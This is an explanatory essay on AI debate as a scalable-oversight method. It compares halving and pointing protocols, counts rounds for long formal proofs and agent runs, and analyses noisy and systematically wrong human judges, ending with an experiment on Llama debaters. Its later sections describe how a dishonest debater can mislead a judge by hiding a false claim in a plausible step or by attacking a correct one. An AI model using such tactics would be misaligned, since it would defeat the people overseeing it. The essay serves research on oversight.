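In the example of counting 1s, the circuit needs slightly fewer than a million gates if each gate outputs whether its two inputs differ, so 20 is nearly right. A harder problem may have a circuit of n³ gates, and the guarantee is then about 63 bits, three times the figure in the paper. For problems in PSPACE, the relevant circuit is the one that judges the original debate, and its size can be any fixed power of n. The term O(log n) leaves out that power, so "some multiple of 20" would be an accurate summary.

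Nobody has ruled out that the true number is close to 20 for all these problems. Proving that a problem in NP (those whose solutions a computer can check quickly) required log2(n) + 6 bits would, by the upper bound, also prove that the problem needs a circuit of at least 8n gates. The best such result that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n, and improving on it has been very hard. Even 63 bits is a tiny amount to read, so the error matters little for the case for debate, but it does matter to anyone who wants to use 20 as an estimate of how many bits must be read.

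### Bits and a person's time

A bit count is a poor guide to how long a human judge will take. Of the 63 bits in the last row of the table, 60 only specify where to look. A person would click a link and a computer would find the place. The lower bound also mostly concerns finding the place, so it doesn't set a minimum for human effort.

The three remaining bits are quick to check because they are the inputs and output of one gate. The steps of a prose argument are much larger. To judge whether the wage study could fairly drop 212 people, someone may have to read how the programme recorded incomes and think about why those records are missing. That could take an hour, whether the argument has 100 steps or a million.

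In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) count the questions put to human judgement, which measures human effort more closely. Pointing takes one such question if human answers are consistent. The time needed to answer it depends on *l*, the amount of text the question involves.

### Arguments too long to write out

The pointing protocol fails if the defender can't write the argument down. A program whose entire memory, including its place in the instructions, is 100 bits can run for up to 2^100 steps before repeating a state. At a billion steps per second, the defender would need about 40 trillion years to write them all out.

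Halving takes 100 rounds for the same computation. Each state is 100 bits long, so the middle states total 10,000 bits, about as much as a long paragraph of text. This is why debate can solve every problem in PSPACE.

However, in the first round the defender has to state what the memory contains after 2^99 steps, and in general the only known way to find that out is to run the program for that many steps. The 2018 theory assumes the debaters can do this. The 2023 protocols don't, but they require an argument short enough to write out, so a debater could also name the faulty step outright.

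The middle of a long calculation can sometimes be computed without doing every step before it. For example, suppose we start from 1 and repeatedly multiply by 3, keeping only the last six digits. We can find the result after 2^99 multiplications by doing the first one and then squaring 99 times. But those squarings form a short argument, so the defender could write them all out and let the challenger point to the faulty one.

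Halving, or a similar method, is therefore most useful when debaters know more about the middle of an argument than they can write down. Strong chess players, for example, are in this position. A complete argument that White is winning would have to cover every possible reply and be far too long to write. Two players can test the claim by playing the game, because each move selects one branch of the argument and anyone who knows the rules can see who won. But the result is reliable only if both play well, because one bad move can lose a winning position.

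Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an honest debater can work efficiently even when no one could write out an argument short enough for people to check. They warn that, with unlimited debaters, a dishonest debater could quickly produce an argument that takes an honest one impossibly long to refute.

### Consulting an argument that nobody has written

Cross-examination gives a challenger another way to deal with an argument that the defender hasn't written out. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation whose states are too large for the judge to read, so the defender can only summarise them, for instance as "the cleaned table after step 500". Many exact tables may fit that summary. Some follow from the beginning of the disputed stretch and others lead to its end, but none does both. The challenger can't tell which half to accuse, because the defender hasn't settled on one table.

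To settle the dispute, the challenger questions saved copies of the defender. It might ask one copy for the income in row 7 of the table after step 500. If the copies usually give the same answer to each such question, the defender is in effect committed to a complete argument, even though nobody has written it down.

Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of the same model, so the challenger can predict the defender's answers. The challenger works out which half of the argument contains an error and keeps halving until one step remains, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the defender then gives a different value for one of those bits, the challenger can expose the contradiction by asking fresh copies of the model.

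Copies also let the challenger name a step by number. The judge then gets that step's result, and each item it cites, from separate copies. For an argument of 2^100 steps, the number has at most 31 digits. The dispute would take one round, as long as the copies answer consistently and the challenger knows which step to name.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Without copies, debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner by trying every possible line of debate in turn, using only about as much memory as one transcript. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and which may themselves be exponentially long. Researchers generally believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE.

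Suppose a short program describes a map with 2^100 regions, and the defender claims that three colours are enough to colour it so that no neighbours match. No one could write out the colouring. The challenger names two neighbouring regions, and the judge asks one copy of the defender for the colour of each. If the map has no valid colouring, any fixed set of answers gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. A defender that makes up colours as it goes along will give different answers to the same question, and the challenger can show this by asking it again.

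*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) also lists debate under PSPACE and debate with cross-examination under NEXP. Hubinger counts a method as reaching a class if a person of limited ability who knows that the model is playing optimally could trust its answer to any problem in the class, even without being able to check it. If the judge can't assume optimal play, debate reaches only a smaller class.

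A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that no machine we can build will solve problems this hard, so no real model will play optimally and the proofs don't apply to the models developers train. Another replied that knowing what would happen under optimal play is still useful, as it is for training algorithms that provably work given unlimited data and computing power. The objection seems right about the class NEXP, since nobody will train a model that can find a valid colouring for every map of 2^100 regions that has one. The mechanism may still be useful for smaller problems, such as holding a defender to one version of a table that the judge has no time to read.

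Optimal play may also be an unstable target for training. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would want to change its own. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates lose unless they make the same move. Each player wants to be predictable to its partner and unpredictable to its opponents, but all four players are copies of one another. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes all current debate protocols as insufficient in some way. It includes the question of whether researchers can add counterarguments and cross-examination to a newer protocol that leaves them out.

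### Pointing and halving compared

For a written argument of T steps, and a judge who always rules correctly, the two protocols compare as follows.

| | Halving | Pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | log2(T) | 1 |
| Rulings | 1 | 1 |
| Judge reads | one step and the states on either side of it, or all log2(T) middle states in the formal version | one step and the items it cites |
| Defender writes | log2(T) middle states | all T steps |
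| Challenger writes | one choice of half per round | one location |

Naming the faulty step outright takes the challenger as many bits as finding it by repeated halving. A pointer to one of T steps is log2(T) bits long, and halving takes log2(T) rounds with a one-bit choice in each. The challenger sends all the bits at once when it names the step, instead of one per round.

When the argument is already written out, the extra rounds of halving gain nothing. An AI system that has done the wage study has already produced its 1,000 steps, so the defender mainly has to number them and add the citations. Halving is better when the states are short and the full text would be too long to write, store or send. It is also better when the defender is allowed to correct harmless slips during the debate, since pointing commits the defender to every line it has written.

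## Counts for arguments of realistic length

The longest proof in mathematics has about 43 million lines when written out for a computer to check. Halving would narrow a dispute over it to one line in 26 rounds. Few arguments that people need to judge will be longer, so the number of halvings will usually be between 7 and 30. The time a dispute takes depends much more on the size of the states and the delay in each round than on the number of rounds.

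### How long real arguments are

Formal proofs are the easiest long arguments to measure because they have clearly separated parts. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote the first complete Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof is 129 pages long. A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, counts 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code in the new proof. Locating a disputed step in it would take 15 rounds if a step is a theorem, 20 if it is a lemma and 24 if it is a line.

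Making the steps ten times smaller adds log2(10) rounds, or about 3.3. Making the proof itself much shorter also changes the count by only a few rounds. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a team of 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, starting from a list of 60 statements and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The new proof is about 1.9 million lines, a seventh as long as the first, and would take 21 rounds instead of 24.

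A line of Lean is usually too small to be a step, because it may contain only part of a formula. About 2.5 million lines of the first proof are software-generated boilerplate. A theorem is closer to a step, since it makes a complete claim, and Anthropic's agents used theorems as their unit of work. Agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before others tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones this way. But theorems varied widely in difficulty, which a count of steps doesn't reflect. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, and another then noticed that its proof needed a theorem that the project had rated at months of work.

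The 43-million-line proof proves the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it in Lean in 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 100 milestones, 2.05 million declarations (named definitions and results) and 43.1 million lines in the Lean version. Starting from the whole proof, it would take 7 halvings to reach a single milestone, 21 to reach a single declaration and 26 to reach a single line.

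The amount of formal argument behind a page of prose varies widely. Axiom has also translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the project's 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean, or some 2,100 per page. The classification needed about 2,900 per page and Fermat's Last Theorem about 100,000. Wiles could cite centuries of published work, but much of it did not exist in Lean, so the agents had to prove it too. An estimate of an argument's length based on its page count should therefore account for how much the argument relies on results proved elsewhere. For Wiles's paper, locating a disputed line takes almost 17 more rounds than locating a disputed page.

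A computer can check the logic of these proofs without a debate, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes five physicists doing this for an OpenAI model's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. The proof has around a million lines in Lean and 1,147 pages in prose. The physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" the prose version. Debate is meant for long arguments that have no Lean version, such as a social science study of that length.

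Arguments this long are also likely to contain more than one error. The agents working on the classification found many small mistakes in the published papers, such as typographical errors and missing conditions. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the new proof had to depart from the published record, about one for every 440 pages. The theorem is true, but a defender who submitted the original papers under the pointing protocol would probably lose.

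### Actions and tokens in AI work

Long runs by AI agents look shorter if we count actions. A *tool call* is one request by a model to run a program, read a file or do something else outside the model. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours* reports that the model made 1,158 tool calls while rewriting a program to run faster on an unfamiliar chip. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's experiment in which the model finished a puzzle game in 3,336 tool calls. Halving the list of calls each round would locate a disputed call in 11 rounds for the chip program and 12 for the game.

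A longer run can take fewer halvings if it is divided into larger units. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* describes a model that spent 16 days building a software tool. It made 265 commits, which are saved sets of changes, and 127 pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the main version. Locating a disputed step takes nine halvings if the units are commits and seven if they are pull requests.

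However, tool calls leave out most of what people would dispute. They record that the model ran a test, but not why it chose that test or what it concluded from the result. If each of the 3,336 actions in the game rested on 100 inferences, the number of halvings would rise from 12 to 19.

Counting tokens gives an upper limit on the number of rounds. A token is a word or part of a word, and Claude produced about six billion of them during the first Fermat run, including its failed attempts. Narrowing that output to a single token would take 33 rounds. But a token can't be right or wrong by itself, so a debate would stop several rounds earlier, at a sentence or a calculation.

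| Argument or run | What counts as a step | Steps | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | page of Wiles's paper | 129 | 8 |
| | theorem in Lean | 29,511 | 15 |
| | supporting lemma | about 533,000 | 20 |
| | line of Lean | about 13 million | 24 |
| | token written during the run | about 6 billion | 33 |
| Finite simple groups | milestone | 100 | 7 |
| | page of the original papers | about 15,000 | 14 |
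| | declaration in Lean | 2.05 million | 21 |
| | line of Lean | 43.1 million | 26 |
| Yang–Mills proof | page | 1,147 | 11 |
| | line of Lean | about 1 million | 20 |
| Chip program, 35 hours | tool call | 1,158 | 11 |
| Puzzle game, 24 hours | tool call | 3,336 | 12 |
| Software tool, 16 days | commit | 265 | 9 |

### Rounds and rulings

The number of halvings is log2(T), rounded up. The number of rulings depends on who chooses the half.

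| Steps | Halvings | Rulings if the challenger chooses | Rulings if the judge chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| 1 million | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 1 | 30 |

An argument of a billion steps is ten million times as long as one of 100 steps, but it needs only 23 more rounds. If the challenger chooses which part to examine in each round, the judge makes no more rulings for the longer argument than for the shorter one.

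The last column understates the judge's work, because the early rulings cover long stretches of the argument. With a million steps, the first ruling would cover 500,000 of them. The pointing protocol takes one round and one ruling in every row, as long as the defender can write out the argument.

### Splitting into more than two parts

The defender can also give several intermediate states at once. If it divides the disputed stretch into *k* equal parts, it has to give *k* − 1 states. The challenger then picks a part that starts from a true state and ends at a false one. Each round divides the length of the disputed stretch by *k*, so reaching a single step in an argument of T steps takes log_k(T) rounds, rounded up.

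More parts mean fewer rounds but more states to read in each. Suppose that every round has a fixed overhead of *c* minutes, for arranging the session and recalling where the debate stands, and that the judge spends *s* minutes on each state. The total time before the final ruling is

log_k(T) × (*c* + (*k* − 1) × *s*).

Take an argument of a million steps, with 30 minutes of overhead per round and two minutes per state.

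| Parts | Rounds | States per round | Minutes per round | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 32 | 640 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 288 |
| 100 | 3 | 99 | 228 | 684 |

Splitting the argument into more parts is worthwhile as long as it saves more time in overhead than it adds in reading. Going from two parts to ten cuts overhead from 600 minutes to 180 and raises reading from 40 minutes to 108. Going from ten to a hundred saves another 90 minutes of overhead but adds 486 minutes of reading.

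We can find the best *k* by setting the derivative of the total to zero. Ignoring the rounding, this gives

*k* × (ln *k* − 1) = *c*/*s* − 1,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only the ratio of overhead to reading time matters, and the length of the argument drops out. In the example *c*/*s* is 15, so the best *k* is about 10.4. Ten is the best whole number, because a million is exactly ten to the sixth power.

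Splitting the argument into two parts each round is best if there is no overhead. If each round means waiting a day for a reply, a hundred parts are best, and the dispute takes about three and a half days instead of 20.

At the extreme, the defender sends every state at once and the challenger picks one step. This takes one round, as pointing does, but the defender has to send the complete state after each step rather than just the step's result.

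These figures assume a judge who follows the debate as it happens and reads every state. If the judge comes in only at the end, and the challenger has played honestly, the judge needs to read only the states on either side of the last step, which takes four minutes whatever *k* is. The challenger still has to check the other states, but a fast model can do that in far less time than a person. The defender can then split the argument into as many parts as it has the resources to write.

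### How much there is to read

At 250 words a minute, a judge can read a state of about 500 words in two minutes. A realistic state may be longer. If each state is 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, then 20 states come to 40,000 tokens and would take the judge two hours to read.

Lengthening the argument from a million steps to a billion adds ten states and brings the total to 60,000 tokens. Keeping it at a million steps and making each state a tenth as long brings the total down to 4,000. A developer who wants to save the judge's time should therefore try to shorten the states before trying to reduce the number of rounds.

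Longer states also make splitting the argument into four parts faster than splitting it into ten. At six minutes per state, four parts take 480 minutes and ten take 504, because the judge reads fewer states with four. With ten parts, the judge reads 54 states, or 108,000 tokens.

Formal proofs can have very large states. Halfway through the Fermat proof, the state consists of every theorem proved so far that a later one cites. Suppose 1,000 of the first 15,000 theorems are still in use and each takes 50 tokens to state. One state is then 50,000 tokens long, more than all 20 states in the earlier example combined. With pointing, the judge would read only the disputed theorem, its proof and the few results the proof cites.

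For a circuit of a million gates, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula gave 23 bits. Most of the difference between 23 bits and 40,000 tokens comes from the size of the items the judge reads.

### One decision or thousands of training episodes

If the debate is about one important decision, such as whether to approve a drug based on an AI system's analysis, 288 minutes of a judge's time is not much, and even a 20-day wait might be acceptable. The people in charge could reasonably choose whichever protocol they trust most and ignore the difference in rounds.

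Training is different because every debate takes more of people's time. At 288 minutes each, 10,000 debates would take 48,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work. If a person instead gave one five-minute ruling per debate, this would fall to 833 hours. If people ruled on only one debate in 100 and a model trained to predict their rulings handled the rest, it would fall to about eight hours.

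The delay adds up during training even if no person takes part. If two models need 30 seconds for a round, twenty rounds of halving take ten minutes, and pointing takes half a minute. A developer can run all the debates in a batch at the same time, but the next batch has to wait until the model has learned from the last, so the delay recurs with every batch. Over 1,000 batches, the debates would take about a week with halving and about eight hours with pointing.

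### Time limits in running dispute systems

Blockchain systems settle similar disputes between parties who may stall on purpose, so their designers have to set time limits in advance. Three of the best-known systems are Arbitrum, Optimism (a similar service that processes transactions outside Ethereum) and Cartesi, where Nehab and Teixeira developed their protocols. All three now search by halving, which Optimism was the last to adopt. In 2022, Nehab and Teixeira still listed Optimism as a system in which the blockchain reran the whole disputed computation.

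The number of halvings depends on the length of the computation. Nehab and Teixeira's test on about ten billion instructions would take 34 halvings. The time limit depends instead on how long an attacker could block messages. Nehab and colleagues explain that an attacker might be able to keep an honest party's messages off Ethereum for up to a week in total, so designers allow a *challenge period* of one week to prevent the honest party from losing for that reason alone.

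If every round had its own one-week deadline, 34 rounds could take almost eight months. The systems avoid this by giving each party one allowance of time for all its moves, much like a chess clock. An attacker who blocks messages for three days early in the dispute then has only four days left. Under Cartesi's Dave protocol, a whole dispute takes two to five weeks for any realistic number of attackers. Under Arbitrum's BoLD protocol, it takes at most one week beyond the normal challenge period, because the honest party disputes all its opponents' claims at the same time.

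Fighting everyone at once is expensive because parties must put down deposits. Nehab and colleagues calculated in 2024 that honest parties using BoLD needed at least 13.4% as much money as an attacker was willing to lose, and that those using Optimism needed 51%. They were comparing competitors with their own design, but they explain that BoLD's figure arises because it searches in several levels, first over widely spaced states and then over closer ones within the disputed stretch. They estimate that using a single level would reduce the 13.4% to 0.1%.

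The systems use several levels because hashing the state after every instruction takes a lot of computing. Dave needs only one level because the parties hash the state less often, so the dispute ends at a block of many instructions instead of one. Ethereum then checks a *validity proof*, a short cryptographic certificate that the block's result is correct, instead of running the block. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the block, but the parties need one only at the end of the search.

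The formula also explains why Arun and colleagues could drop binary search for disputes over neural networks. A program can compare 100 hashes almost instantly, so splitting the computation into many parts adds very little reading time.

A single time allowance for the whole debate would also work with a human judge. Debaters could spend most of it on the rounds where they disagree about something difficult, and a dishonest debater could not gain by delaying every reply. The length would have to be chosen differently, because the one-week figure is based on the risk of blocked messages on Ethereum. The deposits have no obvious equivalent when one developer controls both debating models.

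Searching in levels may suit people better than it suits computers. A long argument usually has chapters, sections and paragraphs, and the statements at the end of a chapter tend to be short because the author wanted readers to remember them. In the classification of finite simple groups, the challenger could first name one of the 100 milestones, then one of the roughly 20,000 declarations behind it, and then one of about 20 lines. The dispute would take three rounds, and a specialist could read the milestones without knowing Lean.

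Dave's larger last step is harder to copy in an AI argument. Making the last step 1,000 times larger saves ten rounds in any halving protocol. Ethereum can easily check a certificate for all 1,000 instructions, but no such certificate exists for 1,000 inferences about a job-training programme, so a person would have to read them.

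## When the judge rules wrongly

The counts so far assume that the judge never makes a mistake. The effect of a mistake depends on who chooses which half to search. If the judge chooses, a wrong ruling in any round sends the search into a half that may contain no error, and plain halving never returns to the other half. If the challenger chooses, the judge can be wrong only in the single ruling at the end.

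### How errors add up over rounds

Suppose the judge chooses which half of the remaining steps to search next in each round. Locating the disputed step among a million takes 20 rulings. If each ruling has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or 36%. For a billion steps, which take 30 rulings, it is 21%. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, all 20 rulings are right in about one dispute in 87.

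One remedy is to have five people rule in each round and follow the majority. Three or more of the five are wrong in 0.12% of rounds, so the chance of a mistake anywhere in the dispute falls from 64% to about 2%. This takes 100 rulings, or about 63 on average if each round stops as soon as three people agree.

### Searching with unreliable answers

Repeating every question to the judge is wasteful because most first rulings are right. A better search moves on after one ruling and goes back if later rulings conflict with it.

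Mathematicians know this problem as a game of twenty questions with lies, which *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) traces to Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam. One player thinks of a whole number from 1 to a million and the other asks yes-or-no questions. If every answer is true, 20 questions are enough. If one answer may be a lie, the questioner needs at least 25. After 24 questions, the lie could be in any of 24 places, or there may be none, which makes 25 million combinations of number and lie. But 24 answers can form only about 16.8 million different sequences, too few to tell all the combinations apart.

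The same counting works for random errors. If a judge makes *q* rulings and each is wrong with probability *p*, about *pq* of them will be wrong. These errors can fall in roughly 2^(*q* × H(*p*)) different ways, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log2(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log2(1 − *p*)

is the binary entropy. It is 0 for a judge who is never wrong and 1 for a judge who guesses. The rulings have to distinguish T locations combined with all those patterns of error, so T × 2^(*q* × H(*p*)) can be at most 2^*q*. Solving for *q* gives a benchmark of

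log2(T) / (1 − H(*p*)) rulings.

For a million steps, this is about 28 rulings at 5% error, 72 at 20% and 168 at 30%.

Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov showed in 1974 that a search can come close to the benchmark. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give their result. If the search may fail with probability *δ*, it needs on average at most

(log2(T) + log2(1/*δ*) + log2((1 − *p*)/*p*)) / (1 − H(*p*)) rulings.

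Searches of this kind keep a probability for every possible location of the error. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes an early version by Michael Horstein, who wanted to send a number over an unreliable line. Each question is whether the target lies above or below the point that currently splits the probability in half.

In the example of the sixteen sums, step 11 is the only wrong step and the judge errs 20% of the time. Each step starts with a 1 in 16 chance of being the wrong one. The judge first rules, correctly, that the total after step 8 is true. Steps 9 to 16 now have a 10% chance each, and steps 1 to 8 have 2.5% each. Half the probability lies on each side of the point after step 11, so the judge rules on that total and wrongly says it is true. Plain halving would then search only steps 12 to 16, but this method leaves step 11 with a 4% chance.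 If the judge next rules correctly on the totals after steps 13, 12 and 11, step 11 rises to 16%, level with steps 9, 10 and 12 and ahead of the rest.

The probability that a given step is the mistaken one depends only on how many of the judge's rulings would have to be wrong for the mistake to be there. If the judge rules wrongly 20% of the time, each such ruling makes the step a quarter as likely as it would be if the ruling were consistent with a mistake there. A few more correct rulings would therefore distinguish step 11 from its neighbours.

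Uriel Feige and others found a simpler method in 1994. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) describes it as a walk through a tree, in which each branching point represents a stretch and splits it into two halves. The judge keeps checking whether the target is in the current stretch, and the search backs up a level if it seems not to be. The method needs more rulings than Burnashev and Zigangirov's, but the number still grows only with log2(T).

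The table compares the approaches for a million steps. The last two columns allow a total failure rate of about 5%.

| Error per ruling | Chance that 20 single rulings are all right | Benchmark | Burnashev–Zigangirov, average rulings | Fixed majority vote in each round, rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 28 | 40 | 100 |
| 20% | 1% | 72 | 94 | 340 |
| 30% | 0.08% | 168 | 215 | 900 |

When the judge rules wrongly 20% of the time, cutting the better method's failure rate from 5% to 0.1% adds only about 20 rulings to the average of 94. Gu and Xu also proved upper and lower limits on the number of rulings needed. These limits match for very long lists, so little room for improvement remains.

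These figures assume that every ruling is equally hard. In practice, a state just after the error may differ from the correct one in a single number, while a much later state may be obviously wrong. Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg studied searches in which questions become harder near the target. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, explain that such a search can only find a location close to the target when the judge can't tell neighbouring locations apart. In a debate, it would narrow the error to a short stretch of steps instead of a single step. In a test with a billion locations, repeated voting needed 2.3 times as many answers as Gretta and Price's algorithm.

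Going back also requires every state before the error to be true and every later one to be false. Errors that cancel out break this pattern. Two correct rulings can then appear to contradict each other, and the method will treat one of them as a mistake. The judge could instead rule on whether *any* step so far is wrong, which restores the pattern but requires checking all of those steps. With either question, a 5% error rate is hard to believe for the early rulings, because they cover such long stretches of the argument.

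### One ruling at the end

When the challenger chooses the half, a judge who is wrong 5% of the time decides 95% of disputes correctly, whether the argument has a thousand steps or a billion, and the same is true of pointing. This assumes that the honest debater plays well, so that only the final ruling can be wrong.

Only one step then needs majority voting. Three votes raise a judge's accuracy from 95% to 99.3%. To reach 95%, a judge who is right 80% of the time needs seven votes, one who is right 70% of the time needs 15, and one who is right 60% of the time needs about 65. The number of votes grows with the inverse square of the judge's margin over chance, so a judge who is right 55% of the time needs about 270.

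Collecting votes until one side is far enough ahead is more efficient. This method is well known, and Gu and Xu include a proof of it. For a judge who is right 60% of the time and an allowed 5% chance of failure, voting stops when one answer leads by eight votes, which takes at most 40 votes on average. If the same judge chose which half to keep in each round of a million-step dispute, the benchmark would be about 686 rulings, most of them on passages much longer than one step.

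### When people give different answers

A vote can be wrong only if the question has a right answer. On some steps, careful people disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this in Theorem 6.2 of their 2023 paper by having the defender claim only the probability that a person would say yes to a question.

In their example about caffeine and learning, the defender leaves out a study because of its methods. The defender might say there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study. If the challenger disputes this, the judge asks many people. The defender wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

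The debaters go through the whole argument in order. At each step, the defender states the probability that the result is yes, given the earlier results the step uses. The debaters then generate a random number between 0 and 1 that neither can control. Each gets a number from a separate copy of its opponent, and they add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. The step's result is yes if this number is no greater than the stated probability. The challenger can stop the debate at any step by disputing the probability, and the judge asks people only if this happens. If the challenger never objects, the last result decides the debate.

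This protocol takes up to T rounds, so a million-step argument could need a million. The number of rounds is no longer logarithmic in the length of the argument, though the judge isn't involved until the challenger objects.

Small errors in the stated probabilities can also add up, and the *Lipschitz constant* K limits their effect. If the probability of a yes changes by at most *x* for every question, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than K × *x*. Suppose a conclusion stands only if people say yes to all 1,000 questions, and they are certain to say yes to each. If each probability drops from 100% to 99.9%, the conclusion's probability drops to 37%. Changes of 0.001 have produced a change of 0.63, so K is at least 632. If the procedure instead picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and adopts the answer, K is about 1.

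According to the theorem, the judge needs O(K²) human answers, so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T.

### A constant of twenty million

The printed protocol shows which multiple of K² is enough. It sets *d* to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect 192 × *d*² × ln(100) answers. For K = 1, *d* is 150, and the judge needs

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million human answers

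to settle one disputed step. For K = 10, it would be about two billion.

The number is so large because the judge has to detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point in the defender's probability. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. Reaching 95% takes about 65 repetitions of the debate, as with the 60% accurate judge, and could require 1.3 billion answers.

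These constants are far from optimal. The proof uses a loose inequality, and the usual normal approximation puts the number of answers needed for the same precision and confidence at about two million. Setting *d* to 20 would reduce this to about 35,000. True claims would then win at least 59% of the time and false ones at most 43%, which is only slightly worse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants, and advise readers who are unsure to trust the constants in that version.

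They describe the amount of human judgement as constant, which is correct in the complexity theory sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If K stays at 1, 20 million answers are enough for a thousand steps or a trillion. Research on unreliable search has a more extreme case. The number of answers that Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms need grows more slowly than the number needed for repeated voting, but Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two algorithms needs fewer answers than voting only when there are more than about 10^(10^11) locations.

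In practice, a judge could use the same idea with much less precision. A hundred people can estimate a true share of 75% to within about nine percentage points. That is enough to catch a defender who says 75% when the truth is 50%, but small exaggerations would go unnoticed, and small exaggerations could change the conclusion when K is large.

### Errors that people share

The theorem treats people's average answer as correct. If 90% of people would call a sound study flawed, an honest defender has to state 90%, and the argument continues from that figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

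Adding more votes doesn't fix mistakes that voters share. Suppose people are wrong about 20% of steps on average. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of 65 will almost always be right. But if half the mistakes come from steps that mislead everyone, the majority will be wrong about those 10% of steps however many people vote. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind when people supervise AI.

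Debaters make wrong rulings more likely because they influence which step the judge sees. A dishonest defender can put its false claim in a step that looks right to most people, and a dishonest challenger can point to a correct step that looks wrong. An average error rate of 20% may therefore be a poor estimate of the error rate on the steps that reach the judge.

Irving (2025) argues in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that collecting more answers to the same question addresses random error, but systematic error requires different questions. He proposes a debate that allows for people to be wrong on up to a fraction ε of questions. The challenger may overrule human answers on that fraction, and will choose the answers that help the defender most. The defender can therefore win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors. To stop the challenger from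 overruling too many answers, the organisers save a copy of it before the debate. They can ask the copy whether it would overrule the answer to any given question, and test it on a random sample.

The value of ε depends on which questions it covers. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they usually meet but most of the strange ones that trained debaters would ask. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Dai also suggested that the challenger could use its whole allowance on the few answers that matter to the question being debated. Irving replied that more expert teams with more time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Developers could also raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it slightly. Dai's second problem seems hard to avoid when a debate ends in a single ruling, since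 overruling that one answer would be enough to change the result.

Votes from AI judges would cost less than votes from people but might be less independent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems' outputs may be more correlated than people's because the systems share weights, data and training methods. Sixty-five votes from copies of one model could then provide only as much evidence as a few independent votes.

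### A judge who can check a few facts

Another way to help the judge is to let it check some of the debaters' assertions, but in one experiment with language models, a few checks made verdicts worse.

The researcher had a model write descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, which was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. It could send a few assertions to another model, which had the description and reported whether the text supported them. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, out of 318 debates in each case.

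| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but that is too few debates to show that 20 checks are better than none.

The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from bad checks. In one debate, it asked whether the text said that a penalty was paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The checking model answered "no" instead of "not addressed", which made the honest debater's case look weaker than it was. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater more.

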